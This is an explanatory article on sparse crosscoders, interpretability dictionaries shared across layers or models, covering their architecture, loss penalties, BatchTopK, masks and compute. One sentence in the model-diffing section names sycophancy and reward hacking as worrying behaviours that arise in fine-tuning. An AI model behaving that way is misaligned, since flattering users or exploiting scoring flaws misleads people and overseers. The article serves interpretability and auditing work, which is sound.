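# Sparse crosscoders: shared dictionaries of features across layers and models

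## What problem do crosscoders address?

A sparse crosscoder is a tool for studying how neural networks work internally, especially the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is a kind of dictionary, a long list of numbered units, each ideally standing for one thing the network represents, such as a topic or a grammatical role. A crosscoder uses one list for several layers or several networks, whereas older dictionaries of this kind describe a single layer of a single network.

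Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2024, to address two problems. Dictionaries for different layers of one model repeat the same features, and dictionaries for different models have no common basis for comparison.

### Activations, features and superposition

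A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, the activations, and revises that list in a series of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the activations of each token separately. Both parts add their output to the list they received. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

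$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the running total once attention has added its share. This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that the layers have written so far, so what one layer writes remains available to later layers unless something cancels it.

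The single numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret, because one of them often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, properties of the input that the network represents, and usually assume that each feature is a direction in the space of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the assumption as

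$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on the input $x$. If the assumption holds, adding a multiple of $\phi_i$ to the activations should push the model's behaviour towards the corresponding concept. For many concepts it does. Counterexamples exist too, and Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation that fails in some settings.

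A space of a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model may well represent far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by giving features directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed, using small networks and synthetic data, that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions when each feature is absent from most inputs. Features that share dimensions interfere with one another, so the network needs a nonlinear step to filter out the interference. The hypothesis is still unproven for large language models. It predicts units that respond to many concepts, but such units can also arise in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

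### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing at one point in the model. Researchers record activations there, for example the residual stream after layer 10, and train a small auxiliary network to compress and restore them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

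"Compress" needs some care here, because $z$ is usually several times longer than $h$. What makes it economical is that nearly all its entries are zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The latent's row in the encoder matrix determines when it fires and how strongly, and its column in the decoder matrix, the decoder vector, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the standard version, training minimises

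$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises latent activity, so a handful of latents account for the activations on any one token. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for a pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives examples from a small language model: one latent fires on percent signs, another on adverbs of frequency such as "often".

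Much of the literature also calls such a latent a "feature", but it is useful to distinguish the two, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) does. A latent is a component of the dictionary, while a feature is a property of the model that the latent may or may not capture. In known failure cases, several latents can split one feature, or a general latent can fail to fire on inputs where a more specific one fires instead.

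A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it approximates the computation between two points in a model instead of describing the activations at one. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train transcoders to predict an MLP's output from its input.

### The same feature at layer after layer

Each SAE covers one layer, so describing a whole model takes a suite of them. Two public suites, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, provide SAEs for each layer and sublayer of a model. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such suites take a lot of compute to train and are often redundant. The redundancy arises because features can persist in the residual stream. If layer 5 writes a feature and nothing removes it, the feature is still there at layers 6, 7 and 8, and the SAE at each of those layers has to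 use a latent to represent it.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical case. Features 1 and 2 are present in the residual stream from layer $L$ onwards. The MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them, say by a logical "and", into feature 3, and at layer $L+4$ all three are present. Separate SAEs at the five layers need 13 latents in total, five for feature 1, five for feature 2 and three for feature 3. In a causal diagram of these latents, ten arrows only link a feature at one layer to the same feature at the next. Four more show features 1 and 2 contributing to feature 3, two for each of the layers where this happens. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, with arrows from latents 1 and 2 to latent 3.

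The repetition also interferes with experiments. Researchers often test an interpretation by changing a latent's activation and observing the output. According to *ReSAE* (2026), when they do this at several layers at once, copies of the same information can add up, cancel, or push the activations outside the range that the later SAEs were trained on.

A second difficulty within one model is that several layers may build a feature jointly, so that no single layer contains all of it. This sounds odd for layers that run one after another. Leaving attention aside, though, the stream after two successive MLPs is

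$$h_2 = h_0 + \mathrm{MLP}_1(h_0) + \mathrm{MLP}_2\big(h_0 + \mathrm{MLP}_1(h_0)\big).$$

If the first MLP's output makes little difference to what the second computes, the last term is close to $\mathrm{MLP}_2(h_0)$. Both MLPs then take the same input and add their results to the same sum, much like two halves of one wider MLP. A feature can then be spread over neurons in both layers instead of many neurons in one. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, and they expect it where a model has more layers than a computation has steps. An SAE trained on the output of either MLP would capture only part of such a feature, which is a reason to fit one dictionary to both outputs.

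That argument is based on the architecture of transformers, and the 2024 note did not establish how common the phenomenon is. A method designed for cross-layer features also does not necessarily recover them. *fmxcoders*, a later study, reports that only one or two layers effectively drive the activation of an average latent in a standard crosscoder.

### Matching separate dictionaries afterwards

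A less radical remedy would be to keep the separate SAEs and match their latents afterwards. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) tried this on the Gemma Scope dictionaries in *Mechanistic Permutability*. Since latent $i$ at one layer may correspond to latent $j$ at the next, they searched for the one-to-one pairing that minimises the squared difference between the weights of paired latents, after correcting for the growth of activations with depth. Another language model then compared the written descriptions of the paired latents. It judged almost none of the pairs in the first layers to have the same meaning. The share began to rise after layer 10, where the researchers could follow features over several layers.

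Paulo and Belrose doubt how far this success carries over. They learned from the team behind Gemma Scope that every SAE in the collection used the same random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights, and they think the good matches probably depend on this shared seed. Lindsey and colleagues make the more general point that clustering SAE latents after training could in theory produce the same consolidated list as a crosscoder, but that chance variation between training runs makes this difficult. A crosscoder instead learns the grouping during training.

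### No common coordinates between models

The problem is worse with two models. Model diffing means comparing two models' internal representations to find out how the models differ. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018 and compare it to software review, where a programmer reads only what has changed since the last version. The obvious application is to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours arise at this stage, including sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Earlier methods for comparing networks mostly measured overall similarity, but an auditor would want to know which features are new.

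The straightforward approach is to train an SAE on each model and compare the two lists of latents, but the latents can't be matched by number because their order is arbitrary. Shuffling an SAE's latents, moving each encoder row together with its decoder column, doesn't change what the SAE computes.

Pairing latents by similarity solves the numbering problem, but Paulo and Belrose found that many latents have no partner. They trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on an MLP of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of them. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Many of the unmatched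 latents were clearly interpretable, so they were not simply noise. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's latents appeared in no other run.

These figures vary between SAEs. Dictionaries trained with the penalty on $\|z\|_1$ agreed better than those that keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents, and earlier work found that smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 shared more than 90 per cent of their latents. Still, if over half the latents can go unmatched between two dictionaries trained on the same model, an unmatched latent is poor evidence that two models differ.

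Feature directions are also hard to compare between models. If two models have residual streams of different widths, we cannot compute the angle between a decoder vector from one and a decoder vector from the other. Even if the widths match, independently trained models may use different directions for the same feature. The same problem can arise within a single model's training. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature identified at one checkpoint, a saved state from training, does not automatically have a counterpart at another.

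Fine-tuned models are an easier case. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that an SAE trained on the original model often works well on its fine-tuned version. Using the same SAE on both models shows where the fine-tuned model uses existing features in new circumstances. This method is less suited to finding features that fine-tuning created, because the original model's dictionary may have no latents for them.

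A crosscoder avoids the matching problem because it is a single dictionary trained on both models at once. Both models process the same text. Each latent has one activation per token, computed from both models' activations, and one decoder vector per model. Latent 4,000 is therefore the same latent in both models, and researchers can measure how much it contributes to reconstructing each model's activations.

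### A forerunner: one dictionary for all layers

Dictionaries that cover many layers predate crosscoders. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted a single dictionary, with non-negative and sparse coefficients, to vectors pooled from all 12 layers of the language model BERT. They reasoned that because each layer adds to the residual stream, the vectors at every layer should be sums of elements from a shared set. For each element, they averaged the 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer. The resulting curve shows where in the network the element emerges and how it fades.

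Their best example is a dictionary element that responded to the word "left". At the input, it responded to "left" in all its senses, including left hands and the left wing of a party. By layer 2 most of its strongest responses were to the verb, as in "he left the house", and by layer 4 all of them were. Its activation at layer 4 alone distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, about the same as that of a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

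Yun and colleagues' dictionary gives each element one direction for all layers and lets its activation vary from layer to layer, whereas a crosscoder gives each latent one activation for all layers and lets its direction vary. Yun and colleagues therefore count a feature at two layers as the same if it points the same way, while Lindsey and colleagues count it as the same if it fires on the same inputs. The two criteria can conflict. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the latents of two SAEs can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or perpendicular decoder vectors and identical patterns of firing, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

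*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) returned to the fixed-direction design, using a single SAE for the residual streams of all layers. It reconstructed activations about as well as single-layer SAEs, but a latent tended to be active at only one layer for any given token. This pattern did not clearly change when the researchers first applied transformations meant to correct for differences between the layers' coordinates, which is some evidence against the explanation that features persist across layers and only change direction. Lindsey and colleagues, however, found that the decoder directions of crosscoder latents drift substantially with depth, which a dictionary with fixed directions cannot represent.

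Within one model, researchers can at least try to match latents by their directions or by the text on which they fire. A direction in one model has no predefined meaning in another that was trained independently, but researchers can still run both models on the same text and compare which latents fire.

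## How does a crosscoder encode and reconstruct several activations at once?

A crosscoder takes in several activation vectors, each from a different source, where a source is one layer of one model. A crosscoder for eight layers of a single model has eight sources. One for a base model and its chat version, using the middle layer of each, has two.

### One forward pass

Let $h^s$ be the activation vector from source $s$ for a given token. Every source has its own encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^s$, with one row for each latent. In the basic design of Lindsey and colleagues, the crosscoder multiplies each vector by the encoder for its source, adds up the results together with a bias, and sets negative totals to zero:

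$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_s W_{\mathrm{enc}}^s h^s + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big).$$

The entry $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ on this token. Averaging over the sources instead of adding would make no real difference, because the encoder weights can absorb the constant factor. Every source also has its own decoder matrix and bias, and all the decoders work from the same $z$:

$$\hat{h}^s = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^s z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^s = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^s + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^s,$$

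where $d_i^s$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ for source $s$. The sources can have different widths, since each decoder vector lives in the space of its own source.

Suppose a crosscoder has two sources, A and B, and one of its latents has a bias of −1. On some token, the latent's encoder row for A gives 3 and its row for B gives 2. Adding the bias gives an activation of 4, so the latent adds $4d^A$ to the reconstruction of A and $4d^B$ to the reconstruction of B. On another token, the rows give 0.6 and 0.7. Neither number alone would outweigh the bias, but together they leave an activation of 0.3. A latent can therefore respond to weak evidence spread over several sources. It can also take nearly all its evidence from one source and still write to all of them.

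Because one activation multiplies all of a latent's decoder vectors, the latent's contributions to the sources stay in the same proportion on every token. If $d^A$ is three times as long as $d^B$, the latent's contribution to A is always three times as large as its contribution to B. This is a limitation when two models share a feature but use it on partly different text. According to Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, an ideal crosscoder would give such a feature three latents, one for text where both models use it, one for text where only A does, and one for text where only B does.

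Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder amounts to an SAE on one long vector. If we join the activation vectors end to end, and do the same with the encoder rows and the decoder vectors, the two equations above become those of an SAE. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty differs from that SAE only in how the penalty measures the length of the joined decoder vector.

### SAEs and transcoders as special cases

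With a single source, the sum in the encoder has one term and the crosscoder is an SAE. To get a transcoder, we use two sources, the input and output of an MLP, fix the encoder weights for the output at zero, and leave the input out of the reconstruction loss. The crosscoder then computes its latents from the MLP's input alone and uses them to predict the MLP's output.

Lindsey and colleagues place both older tools in one family, whose members differ in which sources a latent reads and which it reconstructs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes the family in the same way and counts crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones as generalised transcoders. In the basic version, every latent reads every source and helps reconstruct every source. When the sources are successive layers, Lindsey and colleagues call this version acausal, because its latents read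 later layers as well as earlier ones.

### Why the penalty adds up the decoder norms

The full training loss for one token is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_s \|h^s - \hat{h}^s\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_s \|d_i^s\|_2 .$$

The loss has the same two terms as the SAE loss, a reconstruction error and an L1 penalty, but the error is summed over sources and the penalty includes the decoder norms.

If the penalty applied to $z_i$ alone, training could halve it without changing the reconstructions by halving all the activations and doubling all the decoder vectors. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder vector at length 1. In a crosscoder, the lengths need to vary because they show how much a latent matters to each source. Multiplying the activation by the decoder norms in the penalty lets them vary while keeping this rescaling from lowering the penalty.

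Two obvious ways to do this with several sources are to add up the norms, as in the loss above, or to take the norm of the joined vector, $\sqrt{\sum_s \|d_i^s\|_2^2}$, as an SAE on the joined activations would. For two sources, the penalties per unit of activation (before multiplying by $\lambda$) compare as follows.

| Norm in A | Norm in B | Sum of norms | Joint norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
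| 5 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.001 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 5.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.07 |

Adding a small norm $\varepsilon$ in source B costs $\varepsilon$ under the sum. Under the joint norm it costs only

$$\sqrt{25 + \varepsilon^2} - 5 \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{10}.$$

To see why this matters, compare the cost with the benefit. Let $r$ be the error that the other latents leave in source B, and let $u$ be the direction, of length 1, in which our latent might write. Writing there with norm $\varepsilon$ reduces the squared error by

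$$2 z \varepsilon\,(r \cdot u) - z^2\varepsilon^2 ,$$

which for small $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under the sum the cost, $\lambda z \varepsilon$, is proportional to $\varepsilon$ as well. The latent therefore gains a foothold in B only if $r \cdot u$, averaged over tokens in proportion to the latent's activation, exceeds $\lambda/2$. Otherwise the best norm in B is exactly zero. Under the joint norm the cost shrinks much faster than the benefit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so even a slight correlation with the error in B is enough to justify a small decoder vector there.

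The same effect occurs in regression with grouped variables. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) explains that a sum of group norms acts like an L1 norm on those group norms, so it pushes whole groups to zero but does not encourage zeros within a group. In a crosscoder, each group is a latent's decoder vector for one source, so the penalty either sets the whole vector to zero or leaves all its coordinates free to be nonzero.

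*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the sum encourages latents exclusive to one model and that the joint norm does not produce them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained crosscoders with 8,192 latents on pairs of sources from the small language model Pythia-1.4B. They counted a latent as exclusive if one source had more than 90 per cent of its summed decoder norm. The joint norm produced no exclusive latents in any run. With the sum at the weakest of three penalty strengths, 28 per cent of latents were exclusive when the sources were layers 12 and 16, and 14 per cent when they were two checkpoints of layer 12. When both sources were copies of the same activations, neither the sum nor the joint norm produced exclusive latents.

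Those high shares come from crosscoders that were hardly sparse, with more than 2,400 latents active on an average token. Under the strongest penalty, which left 63 and 73 latents active, the shares fell to about 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. We would expect the opposite trend from the threshold of $\lambda/2$ alone, so other factors in training must matter too. The runs were also small, with about three million training tokens, and these counts come from one random seed. They are better evidence for the qualitative claim about the two penalties than for any estimate of how many exclusive latents to expect.

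Summing the decoder norms across layers also keeps the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. If a latent represents a feature at 18 layers, with a decoder norm of 1 at each, the sum adds 18 to the sparsity penalty per unit of activation, as much as 18 SAE latents, one for each layer, would add together. The joint norm would add only $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, so the crosscoder would have a lower loss than the SAEs even if it described no single layer any better.

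Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, but they also see a case for the joint norm, which better balances reconstruction error against the number of latents active across the whole model. The joint norm may therefore be preferable when source-specific latents and comparisons with SAEs are unimportant. In model diffing, the sum can also erase a small but real contribution, making a latent look exclusive to one model when it is not.

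### BatchTopK

The L1 penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, so researchers have to search for a $\lambda$ that gives the average number of active latents per token (L0) they want. BatchTopK, a rule first used for SAEs, sets this number in advance.

In the version of Minder and colleagues, the crosscoder first computes all latent activations for a batch of $n$ tokens. It then multiplies each activation by the latent's summed decoder norms,

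$$v_i(x) = z_i(x) \sum_s \|d_i^s\|_2 ,$$

keeps the $nk$ activations with the highest $v$, and sets the rest to zero. The scaling affects only the ranking, and the surviving activations keep their original values. With the settings of *fmxcoders*, which are 4,096 tokens per batch, 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, the rule keeps 262,144 of about 67 million activations, or one in 256. One token may have 100 active latents and another 30, as long as the average is 64.

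The ranking uses the decoder norms because a latent's contribution to the reconstructions depends on them as well as on its activation. A latent with activation 2 and decoder norms 3 and 1 scores 2 × (3 + 1) = 8, so it ranks above a latent with activation 5 and decoder norms 0.5 and 0.5, which scores 5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 5.

Unlike the L1 penalty, BatchTopK does not penalize decoder norms, so nothing pushes a small but useful norm to zero. Here a larger sum of norms raises a latent's score, which favors shared latents. At equal activation, a latent with norm 3 in both sources scores 6 and outranks an exclusive latent with norm 5. Under the joint norm, the shared latent would score 4.2 and rank below the exclusive one.

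Minder and colleagues worried that this preference for shared latents might hide real differences between models. In their example, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. They tried ranking latents by the joint norm, and also selecting them separately for each model, but neither change uncovered more latents that were truly specific to the chat model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) also ranks latents by the joint norm in a related tool, a set of transcoders whose latents write to several layers.

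If the crosscoder still made its cut across the whole batch after training, the latents active on one token would depend on the other tokens in the batch. It therefore switches to a fixed threshold $\theta$, which is the lowest $v$ kept in each training batch, averaged over batches. A latent is active on a token whenever its $v$ exceeds $\theta$. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same norm-weighted selection and fixed threshold in crosscoders that can take any number of models.

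A latent that is never selected gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it may stay inactive permanently. Minder and colleagues reactivate these dead latents with an auxiliary loss. At each step, they take the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512, and use them to reconstruct the error that the active latents leave in each source. They add the remaining error to the main loss with a weight of 1/32, which moves the dead latents towards patterns that the rest of the dictionary misses. For the larger model Llama 3.1 8B, they also started with $k = 1{,}000$ and lowered it to 200 over 5,000 steps, which they recommend to prevent dead latents.

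BatchTopK also reconstructed activations somewhat better than L1 in their main comparison, which used the raw and chat versions of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. With about 100 latents active per token, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88 per cent of the variance in held-out activations for the raw model and 87 per cent for the chat model. The L1 crosscoder explained 84 and 85 per cent.

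### Scaling the sources and setting the initial weights

Because the loss sums squared errors, a source with large activations can dominate it. If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, the same relative error adds a hundred times as much to the loss. Lindsey and colleagues therefore normalise each layer's activations separately, so that all layers contribute similarly.

Differences in scale also make decoder norms harder to interpret. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the chat model had larger activations than the raw model, so the decoder norms of shared latents tended to be slightly larger for the chat model.

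Even after rescaling, activations on the special token that marks the beginning of a text are often far larger than all others. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) left these activations out in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* because they feared that including them would destabilise training or waste latents.

Delisle and Tan describe a related problem. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in activations. A crosscoder can build that direction from many different sets of latents, and the random seed affects which set it learns. In their crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, only 2 to 4 per cent of the 50 latents most important for reconstruction had a close match in a run with another seed. Using separate output scales for the two sources did not help. When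 the researchers handled each source's dominant direction outside the crosscoder, 83 to 93 per cent of these latents had a close match, and the unexplained share of the remaining variance fell from 35–45 per cent to 27–31 per cent. The share of matching latents across the whole dictionary changed much less. The instability thus mainly affects the latents ranked most important, which researchers are likely to inspect first.

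Training is also sensitive to the initial length of the decoder vectors. Kissane and colleagues used 0.08 for their L1 crosscoder, after one of them noticed the sensitivity in crosscoders that span layers. Minder and colleagues used 0.05 for their L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for their BatchTopK crosscoder, and call the choice crucial for convergence. They also started each crosscoder with the same encoder and decoder weights for the two models being compared. Every latent therefore begins fully shared between the models, and any difference between its two decoder vectors develops in training.

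### Size and cost

A crosscoder with $S$ sources of width $d$ and $D$ latents has $2SdD$ weights, half of them in the encoders and half in the decoders. One of the crosscoders in *fmxcoders* covers eight layers of Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has width 2,304, with 16,384 latents. Its size is

$$2 \times 8 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 = 603{,}979{,}776,$$

or about 604 million weights. The biases add only some 35,000 numbers. Eight separate SAEs with 16,384 latents each would have exactly as many weights, but they would have 131,072 latents between them. Each crosscoder latent is thus eight times as expensive as an SAE latent, and it repays the expense only if it does the work of several.

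With two sources, the same budget allows a much larger dictionary. The crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 latents and about 679 million weights. Training one took about 10 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and collecting the activations beforehand took 8 hours per model on a newer H100. *fmxcoders* reports that training its modified crosscoder on eight layers of the same model took 42 hours on an H100, less than 10 per cent longer than training a standard one.

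Training compute scales in the same way as the number of weights. Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss, but each of its latents took 18 times as much compute to train. With equal training compute, the SAEs reached a lower loss, and at large amounts of compute the crosscoder needed about twice as much to match them.

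That loss measures how well sparse latents describe each layer separately. The crosscoder needed far fewer latents to describe all 18 layers together at a given reconstruction error, because one active latent could represent a feature at many layers.

The results in *fmxcoders* fit this pattern. On Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder had about twice the mean squared error of the eight SAEs (3.29 against 1.58), even though it had as many weights as they did. It also had a harder task, because it had to reconstruct all eight layers from the same 64 active latents per token, while each SAE used a separate set for its own layer.

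## Which layers may a latent read from and write to?

Researchers can restrict which sources a latent reads and reconstructs by fixing some encoder or decoder weights at zero before training. Let $r_i^s$ be 1 if latent $i$ may read source $s$ and 0 if it may not, and let $w_i^s$ do the same for writing. If $e_i^s$ is the latent's encoder row for source $s$, the crosscoder becomes

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_s r_i^s\, e_i^s \cdot h^s + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{h}^s = \sum_i w_i^s\, z_i\, d_i^s + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^s .$$

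Two masks of zeros and ones, one on the encoder and one on the decoder, set which layers a latent may read from and write to. A masked decoder vector stays at zero throughout training, whereas one that the L1 penalty has pushed to zero can grow again if that lowers the training loss.

### Acausal, weakly causal and strictly causal masks

Lindsey and colleagues distinguish acausal, weakly causal and strictly causal crosscoders. The table gives an example of each for a four-layer model. Each mask has one digit per layer, and both causal examples are latents that belong to layer 2.

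| Type | Reads | Read mask | Reconstructs | Write mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | residual stream | 1111 | residual stream | 1111 |
| Weakly causal | residual stream | 0100 | residual stream | 0111 |
| Strictly causal | residual stream before each MLP | 0100 | MLP outputs | 0111 |

The activation of an acausal latent can depend on layer 4 even though the latent also helps reconstruct layer 1. A weakly causal latent reconstructs only the layer it reads and later ones. In the usual design each latent reads a single layer, so the dictionary consists of one group of latents per layer. If $z^i$ is the vector of activations in group $i$, then

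$$z^i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^i h_i + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^i), \qquad \hat{h}_j = \sum_{i \le j} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i \to j} z^i + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^j .$$

In the four-layer model, a latent in the first group has four decoder vectors. A latent in the last group has only one, like an SAE latent, and helps reconstruct whatever the earlier groups don't at layer 4.

A strictly causal latent predicts only what the model computes after the point where the latent reads. The main example is the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its latents at layer $i$ read the residual stream $h'_i$ just before the MLP and predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones:

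$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i \to j} z^i, \qquad \text{where } y_j = \mathrm{MLP}_j(h'_j).$$

The weakly and strictly causal masks in the table have the same digits but different sources. The second MLP computes its output from the vector that the strictly causal latent reads, so even the latent's same-layer target comes later in the computation. The weakly causal latent also has to reconstruct the vector it reads. Both designs prevent a latent from reading later layers to reconstruct earlier ones, which matters for any claim that one latent causes another. Masks also allow mixed designs, such as a crosscoder that reads only the stream before an MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output.

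Authors use "causal" in different ways. Barez and colleagues apply it to crosscoders that read only from layers up to the current one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, define weak causality more narrowly, requiring each latent to read exactly one layer. A latent that reads layers 1 to 3 and writes to layers 3 and 4 would satisfy the first definition but not the second. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* uses "causal crosscoder" for a generalised transcoder that predicts later layers from earlier ones, a definition that does not obviously include latents that also reconstruct their own input. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives weakly and strictly causal latents the same description: they read one layer and write to that layer and later ones. This is correct for the masks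 but omits the difference in sources.

### Which layers and activations to cover

A crosscoder does not have to cover every layer of a model. The crosscoders in *fmxcoders* are acausal and read the residual stream after eight MLPs in the middle layers. (The "masked" in the method's name refers to hiding layers during training, which is a different kind of mask.) Leaving out layers reduces the compute and memory each latent needs but makes the crosscoder less precise about where a feature arises. If a crosscoder covers layers 7, 13, 17 and 22, a feature that forms at layer 9 first shows up at layer 13.

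A local window also saves compute. The crosscoder still covers all layers, but each latent reads from and writes to only $K$ neighbouring ones. In the four-layer model, a latent with $K = 2$ might have the mask 0110 for both reading and writing. Setting $K = 1$ gives a separate SAE for each layer, and setting $K$ to the number of layers gives the full acausal crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues call the intermediate designs "convolutional", after the image-recognition networks whose units each take input from a small patch of the image.

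The sources can also be different kinds of activation, such as the residual stream or MLP outputs. In the residual stream, a latent for a feature that persists across layers needs a decoder vector at every layer where the feature is present. An MLP's output contains only what that MLP adds, so a latent trained on MLP outputs needs a decoder vector only at layers whose MLPs write, strengthen or remove the feature. The same feature can therefore appear to span quite different sets of layers, depending on which kind of activation is used.

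Some crosscoders are trained on more than one kind of activation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* trains an acausal crosscoder on 17 points before and after the attention and MLP layers of TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories. The dictionary is small for so many sources, with 1,536 latents, twice the width of the model's residual stream.

Strictly causal crosscoders have trouble with attention outputs because a latent that reads only the current token before an attention step lacks the information that attention brings in from other tokens. MLPs don't pose this problem, since an MLP handles each token separately and a latent that reads the stream has access to everything the MLP uses. Weakly causal latents can read the attention output itself, so Lindsey and colleagues considered using them for attention outputs and strictly causal latents for MLP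 outputs. They also considered using strictly causal latents for the MLPs alone and treating attention as linear, with its pattern fixed to the one observed on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues adopted this approach. Another idea was to build interpretable replacements for the attention layers.

### The first comparisons of loss and compute

Masks reduce the parameters and compute a latent needs by removing some of its encoder and decoder vectors. The table below gives the number of vectors per latent for an 18-layer model, assuming that a weakly causal crosscoder has the same number of latents at every layer and ignoring windows cut short at the first or last layer.

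| Design | Encoder vectors | Decoder vectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Window of six layers | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Weakly causal | 1 | 9.5 on average | 10.5 |
| Acausal | 18 | 18 | 36 |

With ordinary dense matrix multiplication, training compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of layers each one spans. Lindsey and colleagues tried to save compute with windowed crosscoders, which limit each latent to a few neighbouring layers. They found no obvious window size that kept most of a full crosscoder's advantage with much less compute, although features might well be confined to a few neighbouring layers. The loss changed roughly linearly as they widened the window from one layer to all of them, and a windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute. By that rule, limiting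 every latent to six of 18 layers has about the same effect on the loss as keeping the full span and training a third as many latents.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies cross-layer transcoders to image models and reports that the latents that contribute most to reconstructing a layer come from nearby layers. This is especially true for tokens that represent patches of the image. The token that summarises the whole image for classification draws on a wider range of earlier layers. These results make it attractive to limit latents to a window of nearby layers, which might harm reconstruction less for patch tokens than for the classification token. But the transcoders in the paper had no window, and the many small contributions from distant layers may still matter in total.

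How far a latent writes also seems to depend on how closely its encoder vector matches a single MLP neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures the fraction of each latent's decoder norm that goes to later layers in public cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The fraction tended to be lower for latents that closely matched a neuron, at all four reading layers examined in each model. A uniform window would probably suit these latents better than the rest.

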